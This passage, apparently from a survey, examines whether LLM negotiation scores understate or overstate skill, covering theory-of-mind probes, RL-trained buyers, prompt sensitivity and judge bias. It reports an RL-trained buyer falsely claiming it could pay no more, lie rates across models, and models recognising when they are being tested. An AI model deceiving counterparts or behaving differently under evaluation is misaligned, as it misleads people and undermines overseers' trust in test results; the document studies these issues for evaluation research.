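*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tests whether such failures occur because models lack the ability or because the usual prompts don't bring it out. On four benchmarks, it compares reminders, answered examples and a brief round of training before each question. The models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

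On SimpleToM, a reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, answered examples raised it to 66.0%, and the training raised it to 69.7%. However, the answered examples also lowered the model's accuracy in judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

DynToM, another of the benchmarks, follows people whose beliefs and feelings change over several scenes. Even with a table of everyone's correct mental states in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B got only 42.2% of the questions right and Llama got 22.0%. Each question has seven or eight options, so both scores are above chance, but they are poor. As with the car sellers, the models had the information but couldn't do much with it.

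Saxena and colleagues caution that the help may have supplied some of the missing knowledge and that other elicitation methods might fix the failures that remained.

### Beliefs that never reach the answer

Probes offer more direct evidence that models have information they don't use. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) studied Mistral-7B, a small open model, using short stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions.

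The team trained a separate probe on each of the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Probes on most heads found nothing about Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers identified it with over 80% accuracy. Detecting the words "does not see" wouldn't have been enough, because the correct label also depends on whether the statement under test mentions oat or almond milk. The model must already have combined the two facts.

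But when Noor hadn't seen the swap, Mistral answered only 33% of questions about her belief correctly. The researchers then shifted the model's activations in various directions while it answered.

| Change to Mistral's activations | Character missed the event | Character saw it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Random direction | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| Toward the character's belief | 30% | 96% | 29% |
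| Away from what the reader knows | 49% | 84% | 41% |
| Toward the character's belief where it differs from the reader's | 66% | 85% | 58% |

Pushing the model toward the character's belief alone had no effect, even though probes could read that belief. Zhu, Zhang and Wang suggest that the model's much stronger representation of the facts outweighed it. The last change nearly doubled the share of stories where the model got both versions right. Its accuracy in predicting what an unaware character would do also rose from 30% to 41%.

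This is the best evidence here that a model can contain an accurate belief about someone without using it. The result was weaker in a second model, DeepSeek-7B, where the same kind of push raised accuracy on unaware characters from 47% to 74% but lowered it on aware ones from 73% to 63%. The proportion with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, so the push mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

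Later experiments leave a similar doubt. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7% by changing its activations. If the questions had the usual two options, even the higher score is below the 50% expected from guessing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which representations of other people's beliefs were more reliable in larger models but still shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt. None of these studies examined a model's internal representations while it was bargaining.

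### Newer models that do take advantage

Recent models can use what they know about the other side to their own advantage. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each negotiating with copies of itself. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own gains. In one game, two agents swapped two kinds of resources, knowing either how the other ranked the resources or exactly what each unit was worth to the other.

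When given exact values, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but reduced the other side's gain and the combined gain. The combined gain fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but rose from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5, so some models used the extra detail to find better trades.

Haggling over a single price also produced different responses. The researchers scored each negotiation as

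*W* = 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

where *v* is the buyer's value, *c* is the seller's cost and *p* is the price. An even split scores 1 and a failed deal scores 0. For the invented seller with a $40 limit and a buyer who can pay $70, a price of $50 scores 0.89. In negotiations of up to six messages, telling both sides the exact values instead of just whether a deal was possible raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 0.71 to 0.83. It cut Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

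Both agents had the same information in these comparisons, so the comparisons don't show whether a seller gains from knowing more than the buyer. It is also much easier to work out a greedy offer from exact values for two resources than from a ranked list of ten terms. Still, Erdogan and colleagues found clear changes in offers, so at least some language models use what they know about the other side.

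### Missing skill or missed prompt?

The car sellers might lack the skill to turn knowledge into a better deal. They had accurate information, advice to treat the buyer's critical items as leverage, and in some runs a plan to fill in before each offer. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the sellers lack skill at coordinating trades over many turns. TERMS-Bench offers some support, since GPT-4o mini gained little from learning its opponent's hidden characteristics. The supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also found that sellers who made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, roughly the expected demand. In equilibrium, they would have offered different contracts for high and low demand, so that the buyer's choice revealed which it faced.

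The other possibility is that the sellers were able to use the information but the prompts pushed them toward agreement. Every agent's system prompt included the line "Making a deal is important!" and an instruction not to let the perfect be the enemy of the good. Later prompts urged the agents to converge. The walk-away value was the score of the worst permitted contract, so nearly any deal scored higher than no deal. Under those instructions, a considerate assistant that learns what the buyer wants may well provide it. The more efficient deals between informed agents fit this explanation, as do the recoveries on SimpleToM.

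For short stories, the second reading is much better supported, at least for the larger models. For the car sale, the evidence doesn't settle the matter, because the researchers tried only one kind of plan, on two models, and didn't remove the pressure to agree. The models probably had both a habit of accommodating and difficulty keeping ten terms coordinated through a long conversation.

Rerunning the seller-only condition without the lines urging agreement would be a first step toward separating them. If informed sellers then earned more than uninformed ones, the original prompt had kept the models from using a skill they already had.

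A scripted buyer like the one in TERMS-Bench would allow a more exact test, because researchers could compare the model with an ideal seller:

share of the information's value used = (model's score with it − model's score without it) / (ideal score with it − ideal score without it)

If an ideal seller would earn $6 more with the list and the model earns $1 more with it, the model has used about a sixth of the list's value.

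Researchers could also pause a negotiation and ask the model which of several complete offers is best for its own side. A model that chooses well but never writes such an offer itself has part of the skill but doesn't use it when negotiating. If it chooses badly even with clear instructions and time to reason, it probably lacks that part of the skill.

Finally, they could give the seller a false list, which says that the buyer cares most about colour when the buyer really cares about delivery. If the seller's offers stay the same, the list isn't affecting them, even if the seller mentions it in its reasoning. If the seller starts giving away the colour, it is using the list to please the buyer. If the seller starts charging for the colour, it has the skill that the car sellers didn't show.

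## Does training reveal negotiation skill or create it?

Suppose the invented seller, which got $50 by default and $58 when told to prepare, is then trained with thousands of simulated buyers and averages $64. If it already had the skill that earned the extra $6, testers who reported $58 underestimated it. If training created that skill, $58 was a fair figure for the original model, though anyone able to train it could still get $64.

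### Signs to look for

A large gain from training on a few examples suggests that the model already had the skill, because so few examples can hardly teach a new one. Needing many examples is much weaker evidence that the skill is new. Reinforcement learning may give the model only one score for a whole negotiation, so even bringing out an existing skill could take many examples.

Testers can also run the original model many times. If it occasionally bargains as well as the trained one, training mostly made an existing behaviour more common. Testers have to read the messages as well as the prices, since a good price may only mean that the other side gave in for no reason. A prompt that produces the same gain as training is even stronger evidence that the skill already existed, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the strategy.

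If a gain disappears with a new opponent, it was probably a trick that worked on the old one. A gain that carries over to new opponents and new goods is more likely to be real skill, but training could have either revealed that skill or created it.

### A buyer that learned to open at $10

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, to negotiate as a buyer of Amazon products. The seller was a copy of the same model that was not updated during training. Each side knew the list price and its own limit, and they could negotiate for up to six rounds. Software blocked any sale below the seller's cost.

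A deal at price *P* earned the buyer a reward of

*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

where *B* is the buyer's budget and *C* is the seller's cost. Buying at cost earned 1, paying the whole budget earned 0, and so did ending without a deal. When the budget was below the cost, any deal earned a negative reward, so the buyer did best to walk away. If it offered more than its budget or broke the required format, the negotiation ended with a reward of −1.

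The buyer negotiated for each product eight times per training step, and training made the better-paid attempts more likely. With 512 negotiations per step, the 60 steps add up to 30,720 negotiations. Its behaviour changed in four stages:

- **Steps 0 to 12:** Its opening offers, originally close to its budget, fell sharply, and it paid less.
- **Steps 12 to 20:** It opened so low that the seller often refused to deal, and the reward stopped rising.
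- **Steps 20 to 30:** It opened slightly higher and reached more deals.
- **Steps 30 to 60:** Its opening offers fell again, but it still closed about 90% of possible deals.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion. In one of their examples, a bottle of cologne has a list price of $70, the buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24. The original buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, falsely claimed it could go no higher, and got the cologne at that price. It captured 79% of the surplus between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget, while the original buyer captured none.

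The bluff may have helped, but so did the low offers, and the seller had mentioned $30 as its minimum in its first reply. Liu and colleagues also cite longer conversations as a sign of persuasion, but in their own breakdown, conversations stayed longer when no deal was possible than when one was. Sending the same offers with neutral messages would show how much the wording contributed.

### Obeying the budget or bargaining?

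The next table shows results on 128 products that the buyer had not seen in training. The buyer had also not trained against GPT-5.4, with its reasoning set to high, as a seller.

| Buyer | Seller | Reward | Deals | Over-budget offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | Qwen | 0.01 | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Trained Qwen | Qwen | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0% |
| Original Qwen | GPT-5.4 | −0.27 | 60.5% | 32.4% |
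| Trained Qwen | GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 91.4% | 0% |

Training raised the reward by 0.68 against GPT-5.4. Each over-budget offer reduced the reward by one point, so eliminating these offers accounts for about 0.32 of the gain, or nearly half. Against the Qwen seller, it accounts for only 0.10 of a 0.75 gain.

The higher deal rate against GPT-5.4 also seems to come from obeying the budget. An over-budget offer ended the talks, and 67.6% of the original buyer's negotiations avoided this. If that figure and the original buyer's deal rate cover the same negotiations, it closed about 90% of the ones without an over-budget offer. The trained buyer closed 75%, so apart from budget violations, it lost more deals than before.

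The rest of the gain comes from bargaining. Without the over-budget penalties, the average reward rose from about 0.05 to 0.41. In completed deals, the trained buyer got roughly 54% of the surplus, compared with about 20% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. The trained buyer kept its advantage against Qwen sellers with hostile or manipulative instructions. Its reward was 0.70 against a seller told to beg, 0.50 against an insulting one and 0.12 against one told to refuse nearly everything. The original buyer's reward was negative against all three.

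Training probably revealed the ability to stay within budget, because over-budget offers almost vanished within the first few steps. The original model must also have made some low opening offers, since reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. Whether the original ever followed a low opening with well-timed concessions is less clear, because Liu and colleagues compared the trained buyer with the original's average result, not with its best results over many attempts.

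An easy test would be to tell the original model to open at a fifth of its budget, concede slowly and check every offer against its limit. If that removed most of the difference between its results and the trained buyer's, the trained buyer's main advantage would be a simple strategy that the original model could already carry out. But the instructions would supply much of that strategy, so the test couldn't show that the original model would have produced it without being told.

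### Imitation helped, and practice undid it

Reinforcement learning had almost the opposite effect in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger open model, then trained them against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. All the prompts already recommended aggressive opening offers, shrinking concessions and a willingness to leave, so a lack of advice can't explain the original models' weak results.

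The table shows the 8B buyer's share of the surplus in valid deals. It never met o3-mini in training.

| Seller | Original | After imitation | After imitation and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |

After imitation training, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini on the cheapest fifth of products rose from 1.8% to 31.5%, which suggests that it learned to scale its offers to an item's value and did not just memorize good prices. It also reached more deals. With failed negotiations counted as zero, its share against GPT-4.1 rose from about 12% to 28%.

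The 14B seller became too selective. Its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Its share of the surplus in completed deals rose to at most about 68%, but its average share across all negotiations, counting failed ones as zero, fell from 38% to 34% or less.

Bergemann and colleagues blame what happened during practice on the reward, which gave up to 1.5 points for using the software correctly and making consistent offers, plus up to 1 point for the share of the surplus. The model earned no surplus points whether it refused a loss-making deal or accepted one. When no price suited both sides, the 8B seller made a deal with o3-mini in 4% of cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after practice.

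This explains the bad deals well, but not why the models also got less from good ones. Liu and colleagues also gave no reward for failed talks, yet their buyer's share rose. The two studies used different models, opponents and penalties, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

The reversal suggests that imitation mainly changed how firmly the models bargained, and that practice changed it back. But practice could also have erased a skill that imitation had created. The demonstrations came from a stronger model, so they could have introduced moves that Qwen would not have found on its own.

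### What a prompt achieves before training

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same model. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, covers nine kinds of market, including monopolies, sales by instalment and markets where traders may deceive each other. The buyer's score, called MERIT, is

1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × match

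The price reduction is how far the price fell from the seller's first asking price, as a fraction of the gap between that asking price and the seller's cost. The match is how closely the purchase resembles what the buyer wanted. Oh and colleagues set the weights using 180 people's choices between pairs of negotiations.

Putting feedback based on this score in the prompt led models to estimate the seller's cost and calculate the value of possible deals. For example, with a $500 budget and a seller asking $550, a model might guess that the seller's cost is $400. A price of $450 would then give the model a surplus share of 50/100 = 0.5 and a price reduction of 100/150 = 0.67.

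Across six newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the average score from 1.58 to 1.75 for single products and from 1.54 to 1.79 when buyers could choose among several. The baseline prompt already asked the models to reason before acting.

For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, Oh and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on negotiations that people had preferred. Deal rates are in brackets.

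| Method | One product | Several products |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 1.325 (89.3%) | 0.986 (65.3%) |
| MERIT feedback in the prompt | 1.413 (91.3%) | 1.410 (86.6%) |
| Fine-tuning | 1.332 (89.6%) | 1.459 (93.1%) |

With one product, fine-tuning made almost no difference and the prompt helped a little. With several products, the prompt produced about 90% of the gain that fine-tuning did, without changing the model's parameters. This is the best evidence in the three studies that a model already had most of what training brought out. But part of the gain may come from knowing how the score works, such as how much it matters to get the preferred product.

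The fine-tuned model also did well outside its training conditions. It had trained on only one kind of market, against GPT and Gemini models, but these results cover all nine markets with a DeepSeek seller.

### Training for conversation

Social conversation doesn't produce a price that can be used as a reward, so *SOTOPIA-π* used GPT-4's ratings. A test of whether its gains carry over therefore needs new judges, preferably people, as well as new conversation partners.

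The British persuasion experiments are a clearer case, because the small model could already write the replies that the software picked. Training it to produce those replies first would make existing behaviour more frequent.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same question has divided researchers who train models on mathematics and code. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

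In one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the proportion of problems solved within 256 attempts fell because some rarer solutions had become harder to find.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' results. Yue and colleagues read an original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also found that *distillation*, training on a stronger model's solutions, let a model solve problems the original couldn't solve even with many attempts. This supports treating imitation and practice separately in bargaining too.

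Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can add abilities. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper cited in *h1* (2025), claims that prolonged training can do this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum can, which usually means moving from easier tasks to harder ones. A curriculum could work this way in bargaining. A buyer that always gives in to a stubborn seller never earns a reward for holding out. If it first learns to hold out against softer sellers, it may start to succeed against the stubborn one, and training can then reinforce that.

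*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) partly supports both sides. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. With random sampling, the original model solved them 23.5% of the time on one attempt, and it solved every one at least once in 64 attempts. But 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the scoring ignored formatting, which the paper calls a genuine gain in reasoning. This gain doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because accuracy can rise without the model solving any problem it could never solve before.

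Evidence from short training runs on small models suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. The evidence is much weaker for the long runs used to train frontier models. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that new abilities may require interaction over several turns, which is part of every negotiation but was missing from their tasks.

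### What each answer would mean for bargaining

If this finding holds for bargaining, testers could estimate what training would achieve by running the original model many times and looking at its best negotiations. They should also check what training removes. For instance, a model trained to haggle quickly over price might stop proposing useful trades between salary and start date. But if longer training does add abilities, repeated sampling can't show the limit of what a model could learn, and testers would have to train it to find out.

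A rare skill is also harder to tell from a new one in a long negotiation. Suppose a good deal depends on five good messages in a row, and the original model has a 30% chance of writing each one. It will succeed in about 0.24% of attempts (0.3⁵), so it has only a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the chance per message to 90%, the model will succeed 59% of the time. Training would seem to have created a new skill, although the original model could already write each message.

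Testers can avoid this problem by taking the trained buyer's successful negotiations and calculating how likely the original model would have been to write each of the buyer's messages, given the conversation so far. Yue and colleagues did something similar with solutions to two mathematics problems, and found that the original model was quite likely to write what the trained model wrote. If the same is true of the $10 opening and the later concessions, training mostly made the buyer do reliably what it could already do. If the original model would almost never have made one of the crucial moves, training probably added that move.

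## How can a test understate or overstate social skill?

A tester who reports that the invented seller gets $50 could be understating or overstating its skill. The seller may be capable of more than it could show in the test, or it may have reached $50 partly because the test's design gave it help with the bargaining.

### One wording among many

Early studies found that trivial changes to a prompt's wording or format could change scores a lot. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes work in which an extra space or a polite phrase changed models' predictions. *Promptception* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that formatting alone could shift performance by as much as 40%.

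Some of this instability came from how the answers were scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Scores varied much less when another model judged the answers than when software used rigid methods such as matching exact text. If the software accepts only "$40", a model that writes "forty dollars" under one template looks sensitive to prompt wording, although its answer hasn't changed.

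Wording can affect scores even when there is no single right answer. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how original models are when they invent alien creatures, worded the same request in six ways. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the baseline wording and 7.97 with one of the others, though some of the difference is noise because there were only ten replies per rewording.

For bargaining, the clearest evidence that the prompt affects scores comes from the six-party building game. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues switched four reasoning steps in the prompt on and off: reviewing earlier deals, considering the other parties' preferences, listing candidate deals and planning. They ran each of the 16 combinations 20 times. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 80% to 95% of games across the combinations, while GPT-4o mini ranged from 5% to 65%. GPT-4o mini scored lowest when the prompt asked for every step except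 considering the others' preferences, and highest when it asked for none of them. Qwen's lead ranged from 20 to 85 percentage points, depending on the combination.

Researchers can account for the effect of prompt wording by writing several neutral versions in advance and reporting both the average and the spread of the results. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) recommends this for the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum, after finding that the system prompt significantly affected how models behaved.

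### A considerate or honest manner

A model that gives in early when playing a seller may be unable to bargain, or it may be acting as its developer trained it to. If it gets a higher price when told that only the price matters, that suggests it can bargain. If the price stays the same, the cause is still unclear, because instructions don't change every habit. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had models play a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Claude stayed generous even when the prompt framed the game selfishly.

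Keeping one's own money takes no skill, so generosity in that game can hardly reflect a lack of skill. A tester could apply the same idea to bargaining by adding a task in which the selfish choice is obvious. If a model gives money away in that task too, it probably has a habit of accommodating others, and that habit may also be lowering the prices it negotiates.

Reluctance to bluff can have a similar effect. In PieArena, the share of negotiations in which model judges found lies ranged from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Haggling over a single price seems to encourage lying, since claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. The judges found lies in 46.8% of o4-mini-high's single-price negotiations, compared with 6.4% of its negotiations over several terms.

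Lying went with slightly better results. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a full one-unit gap in lie rates, as between a model that always lies and one that never does, corresponds to 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. That is a correlation, and a small one, so honesty probably explains little of a really poor score. (Grok 4 still got competitive results.)

Whether to correct a score for a model's reluctance to lie depends on who needs the score. A firm that would never let its purchasing agent lie should leave the score as it is, but someone assessing the risk of fraud should correct it, because a fraudster will try to remove that reluctance.

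### Lost deals

A test can also record a failure when the bargaining went well. In PieArena, some of Claude's correct deals counted as failures because it added an explanation to them. In the six-party game, when a model left out the tags around its public answer, the software exposed its private notes, and GPT-4, acting as judge, recorded a leaked secret. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that this formatting error accounted for most of the reported leaks in their runs. A tester can catch such errors by reading a sample of failures and publishing two scores, one with strict formatting rules and one without.

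Limits on length can distort results more. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which then powered ChatGPT.

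| Limit | Deals |
|---|---|
| Minutes, stated once at the start | 4% |
| Minutes, with the time remaining shown every turn | 32% |
| Five to nine turns, no clock | 98–100% |

The first offers were about equally good with and without the countdown, so the countdown alone would have made a competent negotiator look incompetent. The negotiations averaged about 630 words, or just over four minutes of speech, which left little time for delay.

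Turning on reasoning to get a model's best performance can lower its score if the test has a time limit, as happened with some models. Qwen3-8B closed 31% of deals with reasoning off and none with it on, because it spent so long reasoning that it sent only a few messages.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never closed more than 4% of deals in these experiments, and Sehgal and colleagues suspect that it lacked bargaining skill. But in PieArena, which limited negotiations by rounds (six) rather than by time, every model, including Sonnet 4.5, reached a deal in at least 78.9% of its negotiations with other models. The cases differ, but a model that closes most of its deals there is probably capable of agreeing on a job offer.

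Five turns were enough for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but a negotiation over ten terms or with a stubborn counterpart may need many more. Testers can find how many are needed by raising the limit until the deal rate stops rising. Telling the model to keep track of time is less dependable. GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate rose from 2% to 36% with that instruction, but GPT-5 mini's fell from 16% to 14%.

### When a model recognises a test

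A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and this could bias a score either way. It might be more considerate than usual because someone is assessing it, or more ruthless because no real person will lose money.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use. The models' results correspond to identifying the test in a pair, one transcript of each kind, between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

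Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act on this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that mentioning being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. None of this work concerned bargaining, though a role-play with a payoff table probably looks a lot like a test. The most direct check is to compare test results with ordinary use, where privacy allows.

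### Help that the model did not need to earn

Scores are too high when the prompt contains the strategy, as with the instruction to refuse anything under $58. Other prompts are harder to classify. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency, the agents made even more deals. The reminder comes close to telling the model what to do, whereas the countdown only gives it a fact. A tester could check how much the model understood by including cases in which waiting would get a better deal, because a model that only follows the reminder will settle too soon.

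A weak counterpart can also inflate a score, as the games against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 mini showed.

Teaching cases cause another problem because models may have read them. PieArena adapted its scenarios from business school courses, and Sehgal and colleagues used two widely taught cases, New Recruit and Rubbermind. Discussions of such cases often explain which terms the two sides should trade. A model that remembers this can find the best deal without learning anything from its counterpart.

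Direct evidence that familiarity with test material raises negotiation scores is lacking, but there is related evidence from video games. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested models on *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game whose dialogue fans have published online. Models whose output was closer to the fan transcripts did better. In *Super Mario Bros.*, similarity to known material was not significantly correlated with performance. Negotiation cases are more like the courtroom game because they consist of text that people discuss and reproduce.

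Rewording a test question guards against memorisation only if the model has memorised the wording. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about tables, presents every item in 35 formats, so a model that had memorised the answer in only one format would score 2.8% on that item. But a model that has learned the lesson of a negotiation case can apply it however the case is worded. Changing the payoffs so that the published solution becomes a bad deal works better, as Ullman did with the popcorn stories.

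New scenarios need checking too. The six-party game came with a prompt for generating more games. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran that prompt ten times with GPT-4, all ten games were about construction projects, like the originals. Removing words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt led to more varied topics, including a military budget and the planning of a conference. Testers can also base scenarios on real negotiations. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) draws some of its games from documents on climate negotiations.

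### Judges that like the tone

When a model judges a conversation, it may give high scores for polished or agreeable writing instead of good results. Training on human ratings probably causes this, and may also make models concede too early.

In PieArena, model judges also rated each agent's reputation, and agents with better ratings than their opponents tended to get less of the surplus. The ratings may be accurate, since people often like a generous negotiator. But a tester who used these ratings to measure bargaining skill would tend to favour agents that gave more away. Zhu and colleagues warn that their judges may still have some bias.

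Rewriting the judge's instructions may not help much. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 judge prompts for six features, such as how they present the criteria. No feature consistently increased agreement between models judging the same items. Even judges that agree could share a bias toward warm, fluent text.

A tester can look for this bias by having someone rewrite a sample of messages bluntly while keeping every offer the same. If the rating for bargaining skill falls, the judge was partly rating the tone.

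### The best of twenty prompts

Trying many prompts and reporting the best one inflates a score even if every negotiation is scored perfectly. Suppose a tester tries twenty prompts, each on 100 negotiations, and the true success rate is 50% for all of them. The standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

Some prompts will score above 50% by luck and some below. With errors that roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of twenty results lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate:

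50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%

The tester will therefore usually report a false gain of about nine points. There is a 37% chance that at least one prompt reaches 60%. If the tester runs the winning prompt on a new set of scenarios, its expected score is 50%.

Real prompts do differ, so the gain is usually part luck and part skill. Suppose the true rates also vary around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best observed score will then average about 63%, but the true rate of the prompt that achieved it will average about 57%, so only about half of the apparent gain would remain on new scenarios.

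GPT-4o mini averaged 47.5% across the 16 versions of the six-party game. With 20 games per version, the standard error of each version's score is about 11 points. If all the versions were equally good, the best of the 16 would still score about 67% on average by chance, so the actual best of 65% is no evidence that this version was better than the rest. The 5% result is much too far below the average to be luck.

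Li and colleagues faced a bigger version of this problem because they chose the best set of up to five questions from a pool of 20, which allows 21,699 possible sets. They chose using a fifth of the transcripts, then confirmed on other transcripts that the chosen sets still beat random ones.

### What a model says it would do

Some researchers test a model by asking how it would act instead of having it negotiate. In *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues examined how well such answers match the choices models make. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs, such as privacy and security, and ranked the values by how often each won. They then gave the models dilemmas with two possible actions, each supported by different values, and ranked the values again based on the actions the models chose.

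The correlation between the two rankings depended heavily on which answers were allowed. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "it depends" in the first part, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The researchers left those neutral answers out of the ranking, so only the clearer preferences counted. When models could give neutral answers in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because so few clear choices remained.

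The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on how the tester asks. This is a problem for the multiple-choice tests of empathy and propensity described earlier, because the model has to choose an option even if it would honestly answer that it depends on the buyer. Testers who ask a seller whether it would accept $50 or hold out should allow that answer and report how often the seller gives it. In the comparisons of values, models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

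Even a good match wouldn't show that the seller can hold out. The dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* were also written questions, so the higher correlation shows that two kinds of answer agree, not that either predicts behaviour over many messages. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking in its system prompt and told it to follow that ranking strictly. This often made the match worse, including for all the Claude models they tested. The better way to learn how a model bargains is to have it bargain, and to use its answers about itself only to decide what to test.

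### Changing one thing at a time

To find out which error has occurred, a tester can change the prompt, the counterpart and the scenario one at a time. The tester can also score the same transcripts again using a different method to check for errors in marking.

| What changes | If the score rises | If the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: same facts, neutral rewording | The first wording held the model back | The first wording gave a hint or was a lucky pick |
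| Counterpart: different limits and style | The first counterpart was unusually difficult | The model was exploiting a weak counterpart or following a script |
| Scenario: new story and payoffs | Something in the first case hid the skill | The model knew the case, or the prompt suited only that case |
| Scoring: same transcripts, new judge or looser format | The test rejected good work | The first judge was rewarding style |

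One version of the six-party game changed the story but kept the payoffs. Mistral-Small's success rate fell from 80% to 60%, Qwen's rose from 85% to 95% and GPT-4o mini's stayed at 55%, all of which could be due to chance. Another version changed both the story and the payoffs, and Mistral-Small's rate fell to 0%. That drop is certainly real, but because both changed at once, nobody can tell which one caused it.

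*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) isolates the effect of language by having models play NegotiationArena's games in different languages with the same incentives and settings. Language can matter. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, models cooperated up to 29 percentage points more in English than in Vietnamese.

Testers should look at the size of each change in score as well as the average change. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares each model's answers under two prompts and calculates both. If a new prompt raises one model's score by ten points and lowers another's by ten, the average change is zero even though the wording affected both models.

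These comparisons need more data than most of the studies above collected. If the success rate is near 50%, a tester needs about 400 negotiations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference. The conditions should also run at the same time, because a company can change a model without changing the model's name. When Sehgal and colleagues repeated the countdown condition with GPT-5.1-chat-latest several months later, the deal rate was about 23% instead of 32%.

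## What conclusions does a score support?

A tester can avoid every error described in the previous section and still draw the wrong conclusion from a score. The invented seller got $58 with one preparation instruction. The claims that it can get $58 and that it can't get more both go beyond that result, and the second needs far more evidence.

### Four claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who needs it |
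|---|---|---|
| The seller usually gets about $50 | Many conversations under ordinary settings, with buyers like those it will meet | Someone handing it a sale |
| It can get $58 | Repeated success under stated conditions, with new buyers and a prompt that doesn't supply the price | A firm choosing between models |
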